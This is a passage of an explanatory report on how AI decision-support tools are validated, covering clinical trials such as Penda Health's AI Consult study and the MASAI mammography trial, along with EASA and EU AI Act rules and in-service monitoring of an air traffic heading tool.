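| Small live evaluation | Current patients | A few clinicians | Can clinicians use it safely and well? |
| Randomised trial | Up to many thousands of current patients | Clinicians in one group | Is care or health better than without it? |

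*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) compares this sequence to the phases of drug testing.

### Accuracy on stored data and on live patients

A retrospective test is cheap, but a tool that does well in one may not help the clinicians who use it. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

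The result may not carry over to new patients either. A silent trial, medicine's version of shadow mode, tests this by running the AI on current patients while hiding its output from their clinicians. *The silent trial* reports on a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The developers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction a higher risk score than one without. The AUC was 0.90 at first but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. After the developers corrected for these differences, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

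Hiding a model's output also keeps it from changing the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model warns that a patient is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a doctor sees the warning and gives antibiotics in time, the patient stays well and the correct warning looks like a false alarm. A children's hospital avoided this problem when it tested a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the hospital stored the predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians.

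Hospitals sometimes skip the silent trial. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A silent trial at the first few hospitals would probably have revealed these errors.

Silent trials vary widely, however. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that they lasted from two weeks to ten months in projects to predict which hospital patients will deteriorate. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance on how to run them. A supplier's claim that a tool has "passed a silent trial" therefore means little unless the supplier also states how long the trial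 lasted and what accuracy it required.

### What DECIDE-AI asks of the first live use

In a small live evaluation, clinicians see the output and may act on it, so mistakes can reach patients. Vasey and colleagues wrote DECIDE-AI, a checklist of what researchers should report about this stage. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that apply to most kinds of study. A group of 151 experts from 18 countries helped choose the items.

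Several items concern the tool's users. Researchers should report how they recruited and trained users, how often users agreed with the AI, why users departed from its advice, and whether it changed their minds. They should also evaluate how usable the tool is and how users' performance changes with practice. For each significant error, whether a bad recommendation, a software fault or a user's mistake, they should report its frequency, apparent cause and possible effect on patients, and whether anyone could correct it.

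Vasey and colleagues point out that human factors evaluations are common in aviation, but few clinical AI studies report them. The table compares their checklist with the usual parts of a SESAR validation report.

| Subject | DECIDE-AI | SESAR validation report |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Results for outcomes chosen in advance, with no required pass mark | A verdict on each criterion in the plan |
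| Work without the tool | Optional comparison | Reference scenario |
| Changes | Timing, reason and effect of each change to the AI during the study | Every deviation from the plan, with the reason |
| Disagreement with the AI | How often and why users departed from its advice | Depends on the plan's criteria |
| Errors | Frequency, cause and possible harm | Faults become revised requirements |
| Conclusion | Whether the results support the intended use | Recommendations and a maturity level |

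Clinical and aviation teams could borrow from each other. DECIDE-AI's item on disagreement would have been useful in PROSA's Rome exercise, which had no log of controllers' corrections. But a clinical team can complete all 27 items of DECIDE-AI without stating what result would have been bad enough to stop. The checklist also leaves out users' trust, because the experts knew of no generally accepted way to measure it. Aviation teams do measure trust, with questionnaires of uncertain value.

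Vasey and colleagues warn that following the checklist does not make a study good. The checklist makes omissions easier to see, and a reporting guideline probably can't do more than that.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda Health's large live study of an assistant called AI Consult. Penda is a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, and the users were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks their notes as they type and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they don't have to follow it.

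The first month of live use revealed problems that earlier testing had missed. Penda's staff watched clinicians and found that advice was arriving late because the system was handling many requests at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when even instant advice was too late.

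Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of a random sample of visits. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

Part of this improvement may come from fuller notes rather than better care. The raters saw only written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to record more. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking and examination errors, where fuller notes would help most. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, so independent confirmation was desirable.

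Installing the tool was not enough to change what clinicians did. AI Consult ran silently for the comparison group, so Penda could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. At the start, both groups left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, which suggests that clinicians with the tool often ignored it. Penda then coached them and showed each one how they ranked against colleagues on unresolved alerts. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. The later results therefore reflect the coaching as well as the software. This ranking is also risky, because clinicians can improve their position by following an incorrect alert.

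Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 61% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

### The later trial, with patients' health as the main outcome

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the same assistant with a better measure of patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know the group assignments telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and the team lost track of about 1% of patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency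 care, a missed diagnosis and death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 585 patients in the comparison group and 90 in the AI group. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but the trial doesn't establish that the AI made patients healthier.

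It did improve the clinicians' recorded decisions. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the AI. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%, and the panel thought that 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Because most of the advice was good, most of the unjustified decisions were probably cases of under-reliance.

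Better decisions did not lead to a clear improvement in health, evidently because most treatment errors had little effect on short-term recovery. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only 4.3% of the patients in that group who answered the follow-up call were not feeling better. Many common infections clear up with mediocre treatment, and some patients get worse despite excellent treatment.

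The trial was also too small to detect an effect of plausible size. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the first study, the rate would drop only to about 1.74%. Detecting that drop would take roughly 130,000 patients, under the trial's assumptions about how similar patients of the same clinician are.

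The trial may have underestimated AI Consult's benefit because some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used it already. The trial began only four days after the first study ended. In that study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it, which suggests they learned from it. If they kept those habits, the comparison group performed better than clinicians who had never used the tool would have. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool. Models newer than GPT-4o might give better advice, but clinicians would still have to act on it.

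### MASAI and breast cancer screening

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two ways of reading mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the AI group, software used a risk score to assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them. MASAI therefore tested the software, radiologists and reading procedure together.

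Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, in earlier results, the AI group had 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work. But a programme can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

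*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was 18% worse than normal reading, within the 20% non-inferiority margin the team had set, so the trial passed. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI (82 against 93), but chance could explain the difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

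Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was higher with AI mainly because screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women; there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused illness, which is known as overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

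| Study | Clinicians' decisions | Patients' health |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Fewer diagnostic and treatment errors | No significant difference in feeling better after 8 days |
| Agweyu and colleagues | More appropriate recorded diagnoses and treatment plans | No significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days |
| Gommers and colleagues | Higher sensitivity, same specificity | Interval cancers no more than 18% higher; effect on deaths unknown |

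MASAI gives good grounds for using this system in similar screening programmes, especially where radiologists are scarce. Many Swedish regions have already started using it. Other AI products would need their own evidence, because the trial tested one system in one country.

### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Of the 1,000 red alerts in the Kenyan review, the panel judged only 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Because such errors are rare, medical researchers have planted errors too.

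Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

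| Radiologists' experience | Right answers with correct advice | Right answers with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the advice was wrong. Correct advice may have raised the scores in the middle column, so the drop may overstate the harm from wrong advice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens in a clinic.

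An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. In a smaller study of ten British breast-screening readers, the readers' median sensitivity on cancers the AI missed was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they used the AI.

Training may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The experiment included no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

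Radiologists in MASAI also used an AI that sometimes missed cancers or marked harmless tissue, but it made these errors at the rate of a real product, unlike the AI in the laboratory experiments. Any harm from relying on it too much would have added to the interval cancers and false alarms in the AI group, and neither was significantly higher than in the control group. A randomised trial can measure the net effect of good and bad advice, while an experiment with planted errors shows what happens when the advice is wrong.

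### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible adenomas on the screen. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the AI and 40.4% without it.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined whether doctors who had got used to such a tool did worse without it. According to Sánchez, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

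This fits the worry that people stop searching carefully when a machine usually searches for them. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas, or something else at the centres may have changed. The study still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but it couldn't adjust for everything. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last.

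A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use the AI for several months and others to work without it. Both groups would then do colonoscopies without AI on similar patients. Until someone does this, the Polish result is a good reason to check unaided performance regularly but not proof that AI erodes it.

### Why medicine can randomise so many cases

Clinical trials measure outcomes that are much more common than aviation accidents. MASAI recorded 175 interval cancers among its 106,000 women. At EUROCONTROL's old accident limit, recording 175 accidents would take about 11 billion flight hours. Nuclear accidents are also too rare for a trial to count, and the most important test of a control room tool may be an emergency that never happens at its plant.

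Medical cases are also largely separate, in that reading one woman's mammogram with AI doesn't change the next woman's. In air traffic control, turning one aircraft may create or remove a conflict for others, so a provider can't use the tool for every second flight and compare the results. It would have to randomise controllers, shifts or whole sectors, which leaves far fewer independent units.

Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians because one person couldn't realistically switch between working with and without the AI. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the team assumed it would need 1.5 times as many patients. In addition, 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups. Such mixing would be normal in air traffic control, because flights pass from one sector to the next.

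Researchers can also track what happens to each patient, by telephoning two weeks later or counting the cancers diagnosed over two years. Flights are easy to track, but their outcomes reveal little about safety, because almost every aircraft lands safely whichever heading the controller chose. Delay and the distance between aircraft vary more, but they are more like measures of the quality of a clinician's decisions than measures of patient survival.

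Even in medicine, randomised trials can't settle questions about very rare harms. The summary of the Kenyan trial describes the AI as "safe" because reviewers linked no serious adverse event to it. By the rule of three, finding no such events among 4,693 patients excludes only rates above about one in 1,560. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that their trial could not rule out rare harms, and that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. Penda's clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year, so a harm that affects one patient in 20,000 could occur 20 times a year there and still go undetected in a trial of this size.

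## Regulatory approval and validation after deployment

A successful validation report shows that a concept worked with certain controllers, traffic and procedures, usually on a simulator. It does not give anyone permission to operate. The regulator also needs to know whether a particular provider can use the tool safely in its own sectors, and how that provider will notice problems after deployment, since a harm too rare to appear in any trial may show up only in daily use.

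### From the report to live traffic

Suppose the heading tool has reached TRL6 and a European provider wants to use it in twelve sectors. Under the 2023 EU rules that EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) addresses, air traffic management equipment needs a certificate or a declaration of compliance before it can be used, and the organisations that design or produce it need approval. Equipment that helps controllers keep aircraft apart generally needs a certificate from EASA, so the heading tool probably would.

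A certificate covers the product but not the controllers and procedures around it. EASA acknowledged in its *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (2025) that the link between regulated equipment and a provider's whole functional system "is not obvious".

The provider makes that link in its safety assessment of the change, under Regulation 2017/373. It must argue that the service will meet its safety criteria and continue to meet them, and specify what it will monitor afterwards. The research project's validation report can supply part of the evidence, but the provider must explain why the results apply to its own operation. If the project tested pairs of controllers but the provider uses single controllers at night, the report is weak evidence about night operations.

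The provider then notifies its national authority, which decides whether to review the change. The decision depends on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the safety argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. The authority would almost certainly review a control centre's first AI adviser. If the authority reviews the change, the provider has to wait for its approval before using the tool on live traffic.

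European licensing rules require conversion training for controllers when the safety assessment shows a need for it. For the heading tool, this training should cover the tool's known weaknesses and include practice in handling bad proposals and a sudden failure. It should last about as long as the training controllers received before the validation runs.

Introducing the tool gradually limits the damage if the assessment missed something. The provider could first run it in shadow mode on the provider's own data, then use it in one quiet sector with an extra controller present, and then extend it sector by sector. The provider should decide in advance what would justify switching the tool off, because managers who have just paid for a system will be reluctant to switch it off.

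The developer should already know all of this by TRL6. Lanzi and colleagues point to contracts under which EASA helps developers find regulatory problems early. Finding them early is especially useful for AI, because a team that did not record where its training data came from may be unable to find out three years later.

### What EASA asks of AI that works with people

EASA's levels determine which objectives an applicant must meet. The table applies them to the heading tool, using the agency's 2026 description and the sublevels in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*.

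| Level | What the AI does | The heading tool at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without a user or a link to decisions | Sorts old conflicts for an archive |
| 1A | Supports gathering and analysing information | Shows which aircraft will conflict |
| 1B | Supports decisions | Proposes a heading |
| 2A | Completes tasks that the user gives it | Solves a conflict that the controller has delegated |
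| 2B | Takes initiative and negotiates with the user | Offers to take more conflicts when traffic rises |
| 3A | Runs the operation, though a person can intervene | Controls the sector under a supervisor |
| 3B | Runs the operation with no possibility of intervention | Controls the sector alone |

EASA's 2024 guidance for Levels 1 and 2 groups the human-factors objectives around explanation, teamwork, the interface, and the handling of errors and failures. Explanations have to suit the task, the user's expertise and the time available. The Level 2 objectives include helping the user and the system keep a shared understanding of the situation. Applicants should design the system to make user errors less likely, tolerate those that occur and help users notice them.

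These aims are sensible, but they don't specify how well users must perform. Lanzi and colleagues compared the guidance with SESAR's methods and found that EASA lacks AI-specific performance indicators and standard ways to assess human factors. A manufacturer that follows only EASA's guidance could therefore try to meet the human-factors objectives with a few favourable questionnaires. SESAR has a mature human factors process, but nothing that directly corresponds to EASA's "learning assurance", the evidence that developers trained and tested a model properly. As a result, a project could reach EASA with good simulator results but poor records of its training data if it followed only SESAR's handbook.

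For the AI itself, EASA expects evidence of reliable performance within a declared operational domain, the conditions the system is meant to work in. This includes robustness tests, control of software versions and a clear link to the safety assessment. The amount of evidence EASA expects depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. An approved organisation may not need to qualify an AI tool if someone fully and independently verifies all its output. A controller with ten seconds to look at a heading does not verify it that thoroughly, so the presence of a controller is a poor reason to ask for less evidence.

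EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a proposal for detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that systems could not keep learning during certified operations. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. Organisations would also have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records. At first, EASA would limit how critical to safety an AI system may be.

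The proposal covers the general framework, and the rules for each aviation field must come later. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists the regulations on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing among those EASA intends to amend. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would do this in 2026. The second proposal had not appeared on EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* by the end of May, and the agency's September conference paper mentions only the first. EASA consulted until 12 August on the next issue of its guidance, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI. For now, a provider has to work with the existing aviation rules and treat the guidance and the proposal as the best indication of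 what EASA will want.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority. That position would allow the heading tool at Level 1B but rule out most of Level 2. The association is right that authority should not pass to AI by default, but a strict ban on Level 2 would not solve over-reliance at Level 1. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the agency moving over-reliance from its ethics assessment to human factors. This is a good move because a simulator exercise can measure over-reliance.

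### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely too much on the system.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since people who know about it can still accept bad advice. A developer might offer an override button and a page of warnings as evidence of compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An exercise testing whether operators catch planted errors would be much better evidence that oversight works, but Article 14 does not specify one.

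The article applies differently in the three fields. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Tool | How Article 14 reaches it | From |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety component in electricity supply | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical AI that needs an outside body's assessment under device law | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
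| AI safety component in air traffic control | Through aviation rules | When the EU adopts and applies those rules |

The AI Act lists civil aviation law in a part of its annexes to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 14 is not one of them. The entry covers only drones and their equipment, so an air traffic controller's tool falls outside even that. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes aviation rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendment extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation and left aviation's own authorities in charge. The duty has applied since 27 July 2026, but it binds the Commission, not a provider with a new tool. The phrase "take into account" also leaves room for aviation rules that differ from Article 14.

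For tools under the Act's direct rules, the amendment exempts systems on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption avoids a rush of assessments, but it gives suppliers a reason to leave an old model unchanged when a redesign would make it safer.

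### What can invalidate a validation

A validation result applies to a particular combination of tool, users, procedures and working conditions. The table lists common ways this combination changes.

| Change | What may no longer be true | Possible sign in service | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | The tool's errors are of a known kind | Controllers reject advice in new situations | Recorded-traffic tests, then planted errors if the errors have changed |
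| Different traffic or patients | The tool is accurate on live data | More cases unlike the training data | Shadow mode or a silent trial |
| New interface | Operators notice and understand the advice | Response times change | A small simulation with good and bad advice |
| New procedures or staffing | The right person has time to check | Operators invent workarounds | A simulation with the new roles |
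| New habits or fading skills | Operators catch errors and can work alone | Almost every proposal gets accepted | Planted errors and work without the tool |

Some of these changes are easy to miss because they don't involve installing anything new. The kidney model in the silent trial fell to chance level after the infant population and the image format changed. Operators can also change unnoticed. The JARVIS exercise used controllers with more than ten years' experience, nearly all of it presumably without an AI adviser. If such a tool enters service, new controllers will eventually qualify having never worked without it, and the original results may not apply to them. Experienced operators may also lose skills, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested.

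Small changes can also add up. A supplier might release five updates in two years, each too minor to require a simulation, and end up with a tool very different from the one controllers tested. The provider should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one that went through a human-in-the-loop exercise.

### Monitoring in service

EASA suggests that authorities ask how a provider will detect worsening performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. For the heading tool, the most useful check is to replay every proposal in a fast-time simulation and count those that would have created a new conflict. Acceptance rates can't replace this check, for the same reason they make a poor success criterion.

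Suppose each sector gets 10 proposals an hour for 16 hours a day, and one in 1,000 is bad. Twelve sectors would produce about 58 bad proposals a month. If the rate doubled in every sector, the monthly count would rise to about 115, which would be easy to notice.

A problem in one sector is harder to detect. That sector would normally have about five bad proposals a month. If the provider investigated whenever a sector reached 12, chance alone would trigger an investigation in some sector about once every 20 months. But if the error rate in one sector doubled, its count would reach 12 in only about one month in four. The provider could set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms, or combine counts over several months and find the problem later. It should also group errors by situation, since the same fault with climbing aircraft may affect four sectors.

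Some events should trigger an immediate investigation, whatever the monthly count. These include a loss of separation after a controller followed the tool's advice, a sector change that alters the main traffic flows, and several reports of the same strange proposal. Investigators can then decide whether to repeat an exercise.

In the meantime, the provider can restrict the tool, for instance by turning it off in thunderstorms or in one sector. Software should enforce such limits where possible, because a rule that controllers must ignore the tool, for example when aircraft are climbing through a certain layer of airspace, gives them one more thing to remember at the busiest moment. The display should also show when advice is unavailable, or controllers may take its absence to mean that there is no conflict.

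### A model update

Suppose a new departure route has made the heading tool less reliable with climbing aircraft. The manufacturer retrains the model without changing the display or procedures. On 50,000 recorded conflicts, the old model makes 50 bad proposals and the new one makes 30.

However, the new model makes different errors. Of its 30 bad proposals, 12 involve climbing aircraft, a weakness controllers know about. The other 18 are unfamiliar, and 14 of them involve slow aircraft descending towards a regional airport. Suppose controllers accept 10% of the errors they have learned to expect and 30% of unfamiliar ones.

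| Version | Familiar errors | Unfamiliar errors | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 0 | 5.0 |
| New model | 12 | 18 | 1.2 + 5.4 = 6.6 |
| New model, no advice on the slow descents | 12 | 4 | 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 |

The new model makes 40% fewer errors, but the number of errors that controllers would accept rises by about a third. A provider that repeated only the recorded-traffic tests and looked at the total number of errors would approve an update that made the sector less safe.

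The sensible decision is to release the update but block its advice on the slow descents. Even if controllers accepted all four remaining unfamiliar errors, the total would be 5.2, about the same as before. The provider can therefore release this version without a new planted-error exercise. The update still changes the functional system, so the provider has to assess it and notify the authority.

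| Original test | Repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated software checks | Yes | They are cheap, and the new model may run more slowly |
| Recorded traffic | Yes, for every sector | The errors have moved |
| Shadow mode | Yes, for two weeks | Live data may contain faults that the recordings lack |
| Missing advice | Yes, in a small simulation | The tool now gives no advice on some conflicts |
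| Planted errors | Before unblocking the advice on slow descents | Nobody knows how many of these errors controllers would accept |
| Workload and capacity | No | The number, timing and appearance of proposals have hardly changed |
| Sudden failure | No | Controllers use the same procedure without the tool |

If shadow mode showed that proposals appeared a minute later than before, the provider would have to repeat the workload runs after all. Controllers also need a briefing on the new weakness and the block.

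Unblocking the advice would require stronger evidence. The new model would match the old one only if controllers accepted no more than about 21% of the unfamiliar errors. If 13 controllers were each shown one planted error and all rejected it, that would be just enough to show this at 95% confidence. But if the true acceptance rate were 10%, all 13 would reject the error only about a quarter of the time. The provider would need a larger exercise, and it may be cheaper for the manufacturer to fix the model.

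### Continuous certification and what controllers know

Lanzi and colleagues argue that certification must continue throughout a system's life instead of happening once. Traditional certification assumes that engineers can check a system against detailed rules and that it will keep behaving the same way. A machine-learning system's behaviour depends on data, and its performance can vary in ways that a one-time check would miss.

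The argument for continuous evidence is convincing. In the monitoring example, a certificate issued before the new departure route opened could not have shown that the model would struggle with it. But the method needs more work. Developers and operators who reviewed HUCAN's approach found it difficult to apply and asked for practical guidelines. Lanzi and colleagues also warn against simply extending methods made for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, to generative AI and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

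A more serious objection is that constant updates could make operators' knowledge of the tool obsolete. British controllers use imperfect tools well partly because they have learned where those tools go wrong. A controller who works 100 hours a month with the heading tool sees about 1,000 proposals, and about one of them is bad. If the supplier released a new model every month, the controller would see roughly one error from each version, which is too few to learn much about its weaknesses from experience. Even with yearly releases, the controller would see only about 12 errors from each version.

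*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* notes that electronic "glass" cockpits initially led to a spate of accidents linked to automation, and suggests that the industry's traditional approach of gaining experience may not keep up with AI. Faster certification could make this worse if it let suppliers change tools more quickly than operators could learn them.

The objection is a good reason to limit how often the tool's behaviour changes, but not a reason to avoid continuous monitoring. EASA's proposed ban on learning in operation would help, because controllers would at least know which version they were using, but a supplier could still release a new version every month.

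A provider could collect evidence every day and introduce new models once or twice a year, together with refresher training. Each release should come with replays of the errors it has removed and those it has added. The replays should be drawn from all sectors, because no single controller sees enough of these errors. If an urgent fault appears between releases, the provider can usually block the affected advice, explain the change to controllers in a short briefing, and leave the rest of the tool unchanged.
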